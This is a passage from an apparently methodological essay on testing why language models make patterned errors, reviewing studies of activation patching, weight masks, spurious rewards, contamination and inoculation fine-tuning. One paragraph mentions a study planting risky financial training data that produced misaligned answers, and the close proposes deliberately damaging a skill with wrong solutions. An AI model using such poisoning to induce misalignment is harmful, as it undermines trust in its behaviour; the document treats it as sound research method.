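- **Patching.** Replacing the activations in a wrong solution with those from a correct one lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%. An even blend of the two lowered it to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Their experiments show that a signal can predict errors very well and still be nearly useless for fixing them, but they don't establish that the signal has no causal role. Selection and retrying don't change the original computation, so they don't test whether the signal affects it. Patching made the output incoherent, so it may have failed because it broke the model. In one version on a larger model, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. Those percentages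 would fit a test of 15 problems, with correct answers rising from five to seven, so the gain could easily be noise.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports that signals inside a model helped predict which changes to a question would make the model fail. Shifting the activations in a direction computed for each question repaired some of the failures, and more than matched random directions did. But the method requires the model's activations on the unaltered question, so it isn't a general repair.

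### Switching off an error

*RESCUE* reports far larger repairs. It keeps the weights fixed and trains a mask that switches off individual rows of weights, first using corrected solutions and then using rewards for the model's own attempts. A final step switches back on any rows that don't have to be off for the repair to work.

For ten error patterns in school mathematics, five in each of two models, switching off 0.26–0.74% of the eligible rows raised accuracy from between 0% and 36% to between 76% and 95%. The study then applied the same masks to reworded versions of the problems. Here are four of the ten:

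| Model and error pattern | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, keeping track of a changing quantity | 1% → 91% | 17% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B, averages that drop the lowest value | 4% → 94% | 3% → 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, percentage risk | 6% → 95% | 26% → 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scale conversion | 36% → 92% | 35% → 53% |

The original-wording scores are less impressive than they look, because each "pattern" is a set of 100 problems that a language model wrote as variations on a single failure, and the scores include the 80 used to find the mask. When the problems were reworded with the same numbers and solutions, the average gain was only 15 points for Qwen, against 46 for Llama. The Qwen masks seem to have depended heavily on the problems' wording.

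The researchers ran a good control. For two patterns in each model, they started from ten random masks with the same number of rows and trained them the same way. The random masks averaged between 0% and 13.5%, and the best reached 30%, while *RESCUE* reached 90–95% on the same problems. So switching off a random few thousand of the roughly one million rows doesn't work.

But choosing which rows to switch off by checking what raises accuracy is itself a kind of training. Like fine-tuning, it shows that a small change can correct the error, but not what produced the error. Switching off those rows might compensate for a fault somewhere else.

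The study also gives a reason for caution about (d), since whether more data helps can depend on how the training applies it. The researchers trained both models on corrected solutions to a mixed set of failures. When training could change only the rows picked by the mask, Llama's score on the GSM8K benchmark rose from 73% to 77%. With an ordinary adapter trained on the same data, it fell to 50%. Each result comes from one seed, but a 27-point difference is hard to attribute to noise.

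A causal explanation is more convincing when an experimenter can both remove the error and create it. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model was always wrong when the prompt used a question-and-answer format and always right in a plainer format. Sandoval copied the output of one layer's attention, the part that moves information between words, from the plain format into the question-and-answer format. This corrected the answer, and copying in the opposite direction caused the error. Copying whole layers produced gibberish, much as patching did for Yuan and colleagues.

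Here, editing the input and editing the model's internals gave the same result, but the evidence comes from essentially one question. The model always chose its most likely word, so asking the question 1,000 times added very little. Sandoval tried four other pairs of numbers, but only one produced the error, and the repair failed on that pair.

### Why the methods can disagree

Suppose a model learned a faulty shortcut for trigonometry from 1,000 bad examples, and any 100 of them would have been enough. If we remove 250 and retrain, the model still learns the shortcut from the other 750, so the removed examples look harmless. But adding any 100 of the removed examples to a clean dataset would teach the shortcut, which makes them look like the cause. Both results are correct, because any 100 examples are sufficient to produce the error but no particular 100 are necessary.

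Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the usual example, two marksmen shoot a prisoner at the same moment. If either had missed, the prisoner would still have died, but it would be odd to conclude that neither shot was a cause.

In the planted case in the OLMo 3 study, removing half of the risky financial examples at random also reduced misaligned answers by only about a quarter. Coding examples alone could bring out most of the assistant behaviors, so it isn't surprising that removing the most suspicious 10% of a mixed dataset left them in place. An experimenter who gets no effect from a small removal should try a much larger one, and also try adding the suspected examples to data that doesn't produce the behavior.

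Components inside the model can also be redundant. In Sandoval's experiment, copying any eight of 16 particular attention heads corrected the answer, but copying only seven never did. No single head was necessary, so testing them one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

Sometimes no training example teaches the error. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained small models to classify sequences of brackets. A model could learn to check that the brackets nest properly, or only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but only the first would reject ")(". Changing the weight of certain sequences, such as ones that were almost properly nested, changed how many models learned each rule. If a model had learned to count, a search for training examples that demonstrate the mistake would find nothing to remove,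 but adding examples that the two rules classify differently could still fix the error.

The methods can also disagree because the explanation is wrong. For the invented trigonometry benchmark from the first section, compare what each test should find if the topic causes the errors and if length does:

| Test | If trigonometry is the cause | If length is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on trigonometry problems, most of them long | Errors fall | Errors fall |
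| Replace the trigonometry with another topic at the same length | Errors fall | No change |
| Shorten the problems but keep the trigonometry | No change | Errors fall |

Editing test items is the only one of the three tests that distinguishes between the explanations. If a team has already found a gain from targeted training, editing a few hundred items is usually the easiest way to learn whether the pattern caused the errors.

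## What does a modest improvement on the target domain show?

Suppose the team in the running example has done enough training runs and gathered enough test items to trust that the targeted arm beats the generic arm by 2 points on trigonometry problems. Claim (d), that more data on the property reduces the errors, has then passed its test for this model and this training recipe. The result gives much less support to claim (c), that the model failed at trigonometry because it had seen too little of it.

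### Reasoning backwards from a remedy

Doctors call this mistake reasoning *ex juvantibus*, or "from what helps". Lacasse and Leo (2005), in *Serotonin and Depression*, criticized advertisements that presented depression as a shortage of the brain chemical serotonin. Nobody had shown the shortage directly, so the success of drugs that act on serotonin was often cited as indirect support. They replied that aspirin cures headaches, but this doesn't prove that headaches come from low levels of aspirin in the brain. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a later review, mentions other ways the drugs might work, such as an amplified placebo effect or a general blunting of emotion.

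A gain from fine-tuning shows that adding the trigonometry data is enough to remove some of the errors, but not that a lack of such data caused them. The model may have seen plenty of trigonometry and learned it badly, or learned it well and lost it in a later training phase, or it may know the subject and fail to use what it knows. More trigonometry data could help in all of these cases.

The effect of training examples also depends on when the model sees them. König and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can measure a different effect from retraining, and point out that models tend to forget examples they saw only once, early in pretraining. In fine-tuning, the model sees the examples last, and often several times. So even if three passes over 128 problems raise a score, the same problems might have made no difference if they had been scattered through pretraining.

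If anything, improvement from only 128 problems is evidence against a shortage of trigonometry in the training data. A modern language model's pretraining data almost certainly includes thousands of pages of trigonometry, and it would be odd if 128 more problems supplied something those pages lacked. It seems more likely that the problems changed how the model uses what it had already learned.

### Evidence for a shortage in the original data

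The serotonin debate also suggests what better evidence for (c) would look like. Researchers compared traces of serotonin in patients and healthy people, tried to bring on depression by depleting serotonin, and compared the drugs with treatments that hardly affect it. Lacasse and Leo describe the first results as mixed and the second as inconsistent, and they cite trials in which the other treatments worked about as well. A team could do the equivalent for trigonometry:

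- **Measure the shortage.** Count the trigonometry in the original training data, and compare it with the amount for other topics of similar difficulty. If the model handles equally rare topics well, rarity is a poor explanation.
- **Create the shortage.** Take a model that is good at trigonometry, retrain it with most of the trigonometry removed, and see whether the same errors appear.
- **Fill the shortage at the time.** Replace some of the original training documents with trigonometry, and repeat that stretch of training from a saved copy of the model. Nadkarni and colleagues describe this method of editing documents and retraining.
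- **Try other remedies.** If generic problems reduce the trigonometry errors just as much, the gain gives no reason to suspect a shortage of trigonometry in particular.

Auditing the training data can help when people suspect that it is wrong rather than incomplete. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) trained a Mistral model to advise students who want to study abroad, using conversations that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro had written. The fine-tuned model made four confident factual errors on questions about topics like healthcare and scholarships, while the original model made none on the same questions. Hosen found all four errors in the training answers. In a random sample of 40 training answers, an estimated 28–40% contained a factual error.

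These errors support (c) better than any gain from further training could, because they appeared only after the training and match its content. But there are only four of them, and the case would be complete only if a model trained on corrected answers no longer made them.

### Would other training have done as well?

Even (d) can be misread, because the trigonometry in the new data may have little to do with the gain. One possibility is that almost any extra training would have helped. He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, provide a way to estimate how much of a gain this explains. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on several datasets, all based on the training problems from MATH, and tested it on MATH and on the easier GSM8K:

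| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 73.0% |
| Original problems and solutions | 44.8% | 75.1% |
| The same problems, with added solutions from GPT-4o mini | 45.2% | 77.8% |
| Only the hardest of those problems | 45.6% | 78.2% |
| Problems similar to ones the model found difficult | 46.0% | 76.6% |
| Problems that need skills the model had failed to apply | 51.5% | 80.2% |

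The last four datasets each had 9,500 examples. Compared with the untrained model, training on the skill-based data raised the score by 7.5 points on MATH and 7.2 on GSM8K. Training on the untargeted data in the third row raised it by only 1.2 points on MATH but by 4.8 on GSM8K, two-thirds of the gain from the skill-based data. The choice of skills therefore seems to matter a lot on MATH and much less on GSM8K, which a comparison with the untrained model alone would not show.

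Training on hard problems alone gained only 1.6 points on MATH (fourth row), which is some evidence that targeted data doesn't help just by being harder. The middle rows are close enough that seed noise could reorder them, but the skill-based arm's lead on MATH is probably too large to be seed noise.

### The answer format

Kirouane and Petrocheilos at first believed that teaching their models to reason in Greek had weakened the models' common sense. They saw a 3.0-point loss, which appeared in all 12 fine-tuned arms they compared. When they asked the same 300 questions again and told the models to reply with only a letter, the loss became a 1.7-point gain, and they withdrew the claim.

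The base model won all 12 comparisons, but they weren't independent. Every arm answered the same questions and was compared with the same base model, so anything that favored the base model, including the answer format, favored it all 12 times. The reversed result is also weak evidence, since 1.7 points on 300 questions is only about five answers. Some of the loss may have been real. On the full set of 3,267 commonsense questions, the released Qwen model scored 6.6 points below its base when both reasoned at length. Among answers in the requested form, it was still 4.0 points behind. Perhaps fine-tuning left the model's knowledge intact but made its reasoning lead to the wrong option more often.

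The same kind of problem can create an apparent gain. The study's first scoring program took the last option a model mentioned as its answer, so a model that gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong lost credit. On one test, this made a fine-tuned model look 29.8 points better than it was.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* describes a similar effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored much lower on the MATH-500 benchmark when questions were wrapped in Qwen's official chat template than when they were given as plain text. Much of the apparent gain from further training only restored the score the model could already reach without the template.

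To rule out format as the cause of the improvement, the team can test every arm, including the untrained model, with at least two answer formats. The formats have to suit the task. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos required answers to logic problems to be a letter alone, the base model's accuracy fell to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The team can also put a few worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, which shows it the expected format without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a training method credited with improving reasoning should at least beat this kind of prompting.

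### Abilities the model already had

A model can also improve because training brings out an ability that it already had, which researchers call elicitation. The most striking evidence is the case of random rewards mentioned earlier. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with increasingly uninformative rewards. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
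|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular, since rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suspected that the training had strengthened the model's habit, learned in pretraining, of writing Python code as part of its working, although it couldn't run the code. Before the training, it did this in about 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers.

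By a rough calculation, writing code more often would account for about 8 of the 21 points gained from random rewards. With code in 65% of answers, those two accuracies give an overall score of 49.4%, the model's starting score. With code in 90%, they give 57.6%. Even if the model always wrote code, the gain would be only 11.5 points, so the model must also have become more accurate when writing code, when not writing it, or both.

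In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening effect of random rewards to a limit in the training method on how far one update can raise a word's probability. The limit is proportional to the word's current probability, so habits that are already strong can grow more. If the limit were 20%, a word with a probability of 50% could rise to 60%, while a word at 1% could rise only to 1.2%.

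Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this effect is too weak to provide a useful signal. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which makes it harder to attribute the gains to a peculiarity of Qwen. In their account, a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so the training does it less harm.

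Others think the model had memorized the test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training makes Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. This fits the finding that Qwen could complete many truncated problems from MATH-500 but almost none from LiveMathBench, a newer test. It also fits Shao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME contest, whose problems are newer than the models. On that contest, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

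Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports gains on newly generated problems. The study used two saved copies of the open model OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in the next phase, which uses more task-focused data. Both copies trained on identical written answers with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later copy had written the answers, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. When the earlier copy had written them, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points. Since the training was the same, the difference in gains must come from differences between the copies that existed before it.

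In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The best of 32 runs greatly exaggerates the typical effect, but the model can't have learned arithmetic from random tokens.

These experiments used rewards, and fine-tuning on worked examples may have different effects. But the same study found a similar ordering of OLMo 2 copies in a fine-tuning analysis that masked the numbers. A team testing the trigonometry explanation should at least treat elicitation as a serious possibility. If elicitation explains the improvement, (c) is wrong, because the model had already learned the trigonometry. (d) remains true, but other data might have produced as large an improvement.

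An arm trained on scrambled answers can show this, and so can repeated sampling. For repeated sampling, the team gives the untrained model 16 attempts at each slice problem that the targeted arm newly solves. If the untrained model solves most of these problems at least once, the training probably made an existing ability more reliable. Repeated sampling works only when a model is unlikely to guess the answer, so it is useless for multiple choice.

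### The teacher's answers and the test items

A model can also score higher because it has picked up the style of the stronger model that wrote its training answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a commercial model translate most of their mathematics test into Greek, and a model from the same family had also written their mathematics training examples. People translated another 250 problems. On the human translations, the base model scored 95.6%, and a model fine-tuned on the reasoning examples scored 2.0 points lower. On the machine translations, the base model scored 90.7%, and the fine-tuned model scored 4.6 points higher. The fine-tuned model had probably got used to the machine translator's Greek, which could happen even if no test problem appeared in the training data.

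Hosen's student advisor is a more worrying case. After fine-tuning, its answers were closer to Gemini's reference answers, so its similarity score rose. But when a language model compared the answers without being told which model wrote them, it chose the original model's answer on 46% of the questions and the fine-tuned model's on only 18%.

Comparing the targeted arm with a generic arm that learns from the same teacher largely cancels this advantage, but comparing it with the untrained model doesn't. To measure the teacher's contribution directly, a team can train another arm on the same trigonometry questions with the model's own correct answers.

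The effect of overlap between training and test items is harder to cancel. In the Greek study, 175 of 450 logic questions shared a run of 13 words with the training pool, because both came from the same public collection. Removing those questions changed the arms' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. Comparisons between arms would still have been fair if the overlap had helped every arm equally, but the range suggests that it helped some far more than others.

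Overlap with the test set is a particular problem for targeted arms. A dataset of trigonometry problems will almost inevitably include more near-copies of trigonometry test items than a generic dataset will. This overlap raises the score on the target slice more than other scores, which is also what would happen if the explanation were correct. Paraphrasing doesn't solve the problem. Spiesberger and colleagues found that at realistic rates, reworded duplicates can raise scores on the rest of a benchmark about as much as exact ones. The best check is still a second target slice from an unrelated source.

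### A broader weakness behind the pattern

He and colleagues describe a problem that asks for the value of k in the ellipse kx² + y² = 1, given a certain circle that touches it. Anyone who groups failures by topic would file this one under ellipses. But the model got as far as the correct equation,

√(k − 1) / √k = 1 / √k

and then failed to solve it. It concluded that every value of k works, when the answer is 2. He and colleagues therefore list the missing skill as solving equations. When they generated training data by topic, they got another ellipse problem. When they generated it by missing skill, they got a short equation to solve.

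The example is less clear-cut than He and colleagues suggest. The model also swapped the ellipse's horizontal and vertical axes, in a step they mark as correct, and still reached the right equation. So it may have been weak at both. Still, in the table above, the skill-based data did much better on MATH than data chosen by similarity. In a smaller Llama model, the skill-based data also gave the best results on all ten skills the model most often failed to apply, including number theory and combinatorics.

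Trigonometry problems often require solving an equation too. A model that is good at trigonometry but poor at algebra would fail many of them. Fine-tuning on trigonometry would give it some practice at algebra, so its score on the slice would rise a little. To test for this, the team can fine-tune another copy of the model on equations that involve no trigonometry. If this improves the slice as much as the trigonometry data does, the error pattern was only one result of a broader weakness.

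### How much of the excess error went away?

A gain of a few points is hard to judge without knowing how large the problem was. The excess error is the gap between accuracy on other items and accuracy on the target slice. The share removed is

(gap before training − gap after training) / gap before training

In the running example, the gap starts at 35 points. Targeted training reduces it to 30, removing 5/35, or 14%, of the excess error. Generic training alone reduces it to 33, removing 6%. The difference, 3/35 or about 9%, is the part that depends on choosing trigonometry. It equals the specificity contrast divided by the original gap.

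Even 9% slightly overstates the share, because one of the 3 points comes from the targeted arm doing worse than the generic arm on other items. Counting only the 2 extra points on the slice gives 6%. If the 95% interval for the 3-point contrast runs from 1 to 5 points, the share based on that contrast could be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

The original gap has to be measured on fresh items, but it may still include errors that no legitimate training could fix. If wrong labels on the test items cause 10 of the 35 points, only 25 points were fixable, and the 3-point improvement is 12% of those.

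He and colleagues' results show how misleading the calculation can be without a control. They scored the Llama model separately on "difficult" problems, which they had identified by the poor quality of the untrained model's answers:

| Training data | All of MATH | Difficult problems | Gap (points) | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 18.2% | 25.8 | |
| Original problems and solutions | 44.8% | 22.9% | 21.9 | 15% |
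| Similar problems | 46.0% | 26.5% | 19.5 | 24% |
| Missing skills, existing problems | 51.5% | 26.6% | 24.9 | 3% |
| Missing skills, new problems | 50.2% | 31.7% | 18.5 | 28% |

(The first column includes the difficult problems, so the gap between them and the rest is larger than shown.)

Training on the original problems hardly changed the overall score but seems to have removed 15% of the gap. Much of that is probably regression to the mean, since the researchers picked the difficult problems because the untrained model answered them badly. The 28% in the last row therefore looks closer to 13% once we subtract the 15% from ordinary training. The training in the fourth row produced the highest overall score but removed only 3% of the gap, because the model improved almost as much on all of MATH as on the difficult problems. A developer would be pleased with that result, but it would be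 poor evidence for any explanation of why the model did badly on the difficult problems in particular.

### Three reasons for a small gain

Suppose the share is 9% and the team has ruled out the rival explanations. Trigonometry may be only a partial cause, with length or something else causing the remaining errors. The team may have used too few examples, and more would have removed more errors. Or the team may have defined the pattern badly.

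A pattern that is too broad dilutes the gain. If the model struggles only with law-of-cosines problems, and these make up a fifth of the slice, a 10-point improvement on them will appear as only 2 points on the whole slice. Most of the training examples will also cover problems the model could already solve.

Some further results can distinguish these cases:

| Result | Partial cause | Weak dose | Badly drawn pattern |
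|---|---|---|---|
| Score with four times as many targeted examples | Levels off | Keeps rising | Levels off, or rises slowly |
| Score on new problems from the program that wrote the training data | High | Still low | High |
| Location of the gain | Across the slice | Across the slice | In one part of the slice, or just as large outside it |
| Effect of editing the trigonometry out of failed items | Corrects some errors of most kinds | Corrects most errors | Corrects errors of one kind, or hardly any |

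Too little training data is the easiest explanation to check, since that takes only more examples and a few more runs. It is harder to distinguish a partial cause from a badly drawn pattern. The team can look for the kind of problem that improved most, define it as a narrower pattern, and train on that. It then has to test the narrower pattern on fresh items, because the kind of problem that improved most in one experiment will have improved partly by luck.

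### Why a small gain can still be informative

The trigonometry explanation can still be right even though 91% of the excess error remains. Nadkarni and colleagues stress that a cause need not be the only cause, and that changing it need not change the behavior completely. To solve a hard trigonometry problem, a model has to read the diagram, choose a formula, keep track of the working and solve an equation. It can fail at any of these steps, so a dataset that helps with only one of them can't remove most of the errors.

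The strength of the evidence also depends less on the size of the gain than on what the rival explanations predict. Suppose all the arms use the same number of examples, the same format and the same teacher, and only the share of trigonometry varies. If the gain came from extra training in general, from the format or from the teacher's style, the specificity contrast should be close to zero whatever the share. A 3-point contrast that is clearly larger than the noise and grows with the share of trigonometry is hard to explain in those ways. Qwen gained 21 points from random rewards, but that larger gain provides no evidence that the model lacked any particular knowledge.

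Two other explanations also fit this result. Each added trigonometry problem might be a near-copy of a test item, and it also gives the model more practice at algebra. Either effect would be specific to trigonometry and would grow with the number of problems added. The team still needs the slice from an unrelated source to test for near-copies and the arm trained on equations to test for algebra practice.

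Even when the results are good evidence for the explanation, generic data may raise overall accuracy more than targeted data. In the running example, targeted training gained 6 points on the trigonometry slice and 1 elsewhere, while generic training gained 4 and 2. If trigonometry makes up 5% of what users ask, the targeted data raises overall accuracy by 1.25 points and the generic data by 2.1.

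## What does it show if fine-tuning does not help?

Suppose that the targeted arm scores 44.3% on the trigonometry slice and the generic arm scores 44%, a difference well within the noise. It is tempting to conclude that trigonometry had nothing to do with the errors. But the explanation predicts a gain only if the training worked, the data matched the pattern and the test could detect the gain. Any of these can fail while the explanation is right:

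| Possible reason for the null | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Too few runs or test items | A wide interval around the difference |
| Too little training | No gain on new problems from the program that wrote the training data |
| Wrong answers in the training data | A hand check of a sample |
| A description that misses the real property | Training problems that the untrained model already solves |
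| A model that can't learn the skill this way | No gain at much larger doses or with more varied data |
| A fault in the prompt, the scorer or the training objective | Correct answers among those marked wrong |

### How large could the effect still be?

A difference that isn't significant can still be consistent with a large effect. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any effect beyond a limit chosen in advance, such as 2 points. It usually consists of two one-sided tests, one against a gain of 2 points or more and one against a loss that large. The tests rule out both at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2.

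Here is the 0.3-point difference with two of the standard errors calculated earlier for the running example:

| Runs per arm | Slice items | Standard error (points) | 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 1.6 | −2.3 to 2.9 |
| 9 | 1,600 | 0.7 | −0.9 to 1.5 |

Neither result is significant. With the larger test, the team can say that any benefit is probably below 2 points. With the smaller one, it can't exclude a benefit of nearly 3. (The t correction would widen both intervals, especially the first.)

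*MoE-Sieve* (2026) compared a lighter form of adapter training with the full form, using eight pairs of runs per task. The difference was 0.08 points on GSM8K and 0.30 on Spider, a test of writing database queries. Ordinary t-tests gave almost the same p-values, 0.753 and 0.771. But an equivalence test with a 2-point margin succeeded easily on GSM8K and failed on Spider, where the 95% interval ran from −2.04 to 2.64. Even the 90% interval would have reached about 2.2.

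The limit has to be set before the results are known, because a generous limit can make almost anything count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a study of model designs, found five of ten pairs equivalent with a limit of 0.02 in loss, and all ten with a limit of 0.03. For a fine-tuning test, the limit should come from the explanation being tested. If a lack of trigonometry practice is supposed to explain a third of the 35-point gap, adding that practice should recover up to 12 points, and a result that bounds the gain at 2 points is strong evidence against the explanation. If it is supposed to explain only a twentieth of the gap, the expected gain is under 2 points, and the same result can't rule it out.

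Tight bounds need many items. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many are needed to compare a compressed model with its original. If two models disagree on 14% of items, as the targeted and generic arms do in the running example, a 2-point bound takes 2,164 items and a 1-point bound takes 8,656. These counts give the 80% power Singh describes only for ruling out a gain. Ruling out a loss as well with 80% power would take about 3,000 items for a 2-point bound. These numbers cover two particular trained models, so seed noise adds further uncertainty.

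### Faults in the data and the scoring

Even a narrow interval around zero does not rule out the other reasons in the table. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the number of training images. The study took a model that measures babies' heads in ultrasound images and adapted it to a cheap handheld probe. Training on two images made the model significantly worse. From four images upwards, accuracy improved steadily, and gross failures fell from 7.8% to 3.3%. But with only 18 test patients, no single number of images was significantly better than no fine-tuning, so a team that tried only one would have reported either harm or no significant effect.

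Wrong labels can cancel the benefit of well-chosen data. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, examined training datasets of software vulnerabilities that overlapped with their own hand-checked test. About 31% of the overlapping samples were labeled with the wrong vulnerability type.

The description may also identify the right topic but suggest the wrong remedy. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) distinguishes failures caused by too few examples of some condition from failures caused by reliance on an irrelevant feature. Varied new examples suit the first kind. For the second, the method generates pairs of images that differ only in the irrelevant feature and trains the model to represent both alike. A language model that applies the law of cosines to every triangle has a problem of the second kind. Its errors are about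 trigonometry, but training it on more problems that all need the law of cosines wouldn't help.

Sometimes a model's errors do not come from a lack of ability. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical outputs. The collapse on BIG-Bench Hard that Li and colleagues traced to a training setting did not come from a lack of ability either. If both arms learn to answer in a form the scorer accepts, they will improve by about the same amount, and comparing them will show nothing about the explanation. A large gain in both arms over the model before fine-tuning is therefore a reason to check the scoring before rejecting the explanation.

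### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to interpret both gains and nulls. Researchers at the time were building challenge datasets, which alter ordinary test items so that models fail and people don't. It was unclear whether those failures came from the models or from their training data. Liu and colleagues compared their method to a vaccine: expose a trained model to a small amount of challenge data, then retest it on the challenge set and on the original test. They distinguished three results:

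- **The gap closes and the original score holds.** The original training data lacked variety.
- **Neither score changes.** The model can't easily learn the phenomenon.
- **The original score falls.** The challenge data conflicts with the original data in some other way, such as a different mix of correct answers.

They tried it on six challenge sets, with up to 1,000 training examples from each. In five of them, a model has to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The sixth is a reading test. All the models predate BERT, and the numbers below are for one model on each task:

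| Challenge set | What is unusual about it | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change on either test |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little change on either test |
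| Numerical reasoning | Sentences about quantities | 100 examples closed the gap, but the original score fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | 400 examples closed over 60% of the gap, but the original score fell by 7% |

The conclusion about missing variety is reasonable for the first two sets, since ordinary text rarely contains phrases like "and true is true". For the other sets, drawing the same conclusion can be another case of the aspirin mistake, because a hundred examples might bring out an ability the model already had.

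The two null results, on misspellings and length mismatch, are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues stopped training when the score on the original development data had not improved for five passes. This protects against forgetting, but it may have ended training before the model adapted to the challenge set. They did try several learning rates and report the one that did best on the challenge set, so a single badly chosen rate can't explain the null results. Reporting only the best rate slightly overstates the gains, though. They also trained a version of one model that took individual letters as input, and it adapted to misspellings no better. The same model's gap on length mismatch was only 2.5 points before fine-tuning, which left little to repair.

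### Learning the challenge set instead of the skill

The numerical result looked too good, since a model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three rules solve 82% of that dataset without arithmetic. The answer is "contradiction" if neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", "neutral" if the second sentence contains one of them, and otherwise that the second sentence follows. A model that learns these rules will close the gap but misapply them to ordinary sentences, which fits the fall in the original score.

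Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, turned this into the general objection that a model may improve by learning quirks of the challenge set. They therefore varied the training and test data separately. They wrote new numerical problems from templates and balanced the labels. On these problems, BERT needed about 10,000 examples to do well, and its score on the original test fell by up to 6.5%. A team that had stopped at a few hundred examples might well have concluded that BERT couldn't learn the task.

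Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new problems in that range, but stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples. They concluded that the model has an inherent weakness and mostly memorizes pairs of numbers. Their earlier result makes this less certain, because BERT became nearly perfect with numbers from 2 to 999 after 100,000 examples. That range allows about a million pairs, too many to memorize if the numbers were spread evenly, so the failure may have come from the narrow training data.

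For a grammatical pattern, the results depended on a different kind of variety. The pattern relates sentences like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". After training, BERT handled new verbs, but when it had trained only on simple sentences, it did worse on complex ones. With only one test set, the team would have missed this, and the result would have looked like a success or a failure depending on which set they chose.

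Later studies with larger models met the same tradeoff. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered questions about tables, which improved its answers to altered questions and worsened its answers to the originals. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) took up the worry about quirks of the challenge set and looked for a better way to inoculate question-answering models. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (2022) used inoculation only as a tool for producing models of different quality, in one case raising accuracy from 35% to 69%. (The similarly named method that Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced is unrelated. It asks for an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows it less afterwards.)

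### A null blamed on the model's architecture

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) interpreted a null result much as Liu and colleagues did. In their puzzles, a model must rearrange a list by swapping neighboring items, and accuracy collapses when a puzzle needs many swaps. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length. On puzzles of more than 20 swaps, they expected a gain of at least 5 points if the model merely tended to produce solutions of the wrong length, and less than 3 if the architecture set a ceiling. The gain was 0.9 points.

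| Swaps needed | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 86.5% | 92.7% | 6.2 |
| 11–20 | 61.2% | 64.9% | 3.7 |
| 21–30 | 27.7% | 29.3% | 1.6 |
| 31–40 | 16.5% | 16.9% | 0.4 |
| More than 40 | 6.4% | 6.6% | 0.2 |

The first row makes this null result much more informative because it shows that the training had an effect. By a rough calculation, training nearly halved the chance of an error at each swap in short puzzles. The same improvement in puzzles of 21–30 swaps would have raised accuracy from 28% to about 51%, so something stopped the gain from carrying over to them.

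It is less clear whether that was the architecture. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they fine-tuned only one model and that larger datasets might do better. The measurement is also imprecise: the 90% interval for the 0.9-point gain, based on the spread they report over three evaluation passes, is about −1.7 to 3.5. This excludes the 5 points they expected from a preference but doesn't confirm that the gain is below 3. The interval also leaves out variation between training runs.

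### Planting a known weakness

Guo and colleagues had easier puzzles to show that their training worked. When a task has no such built-in check, the team can create one, known as a positive control:

1. Pick a skill that the model has and that is about as hard as the suspected weakness, such as solving combinations problems.
2. Damage it by fine-tuning the model on wrong solutions, until the gap is about as large as the real one.
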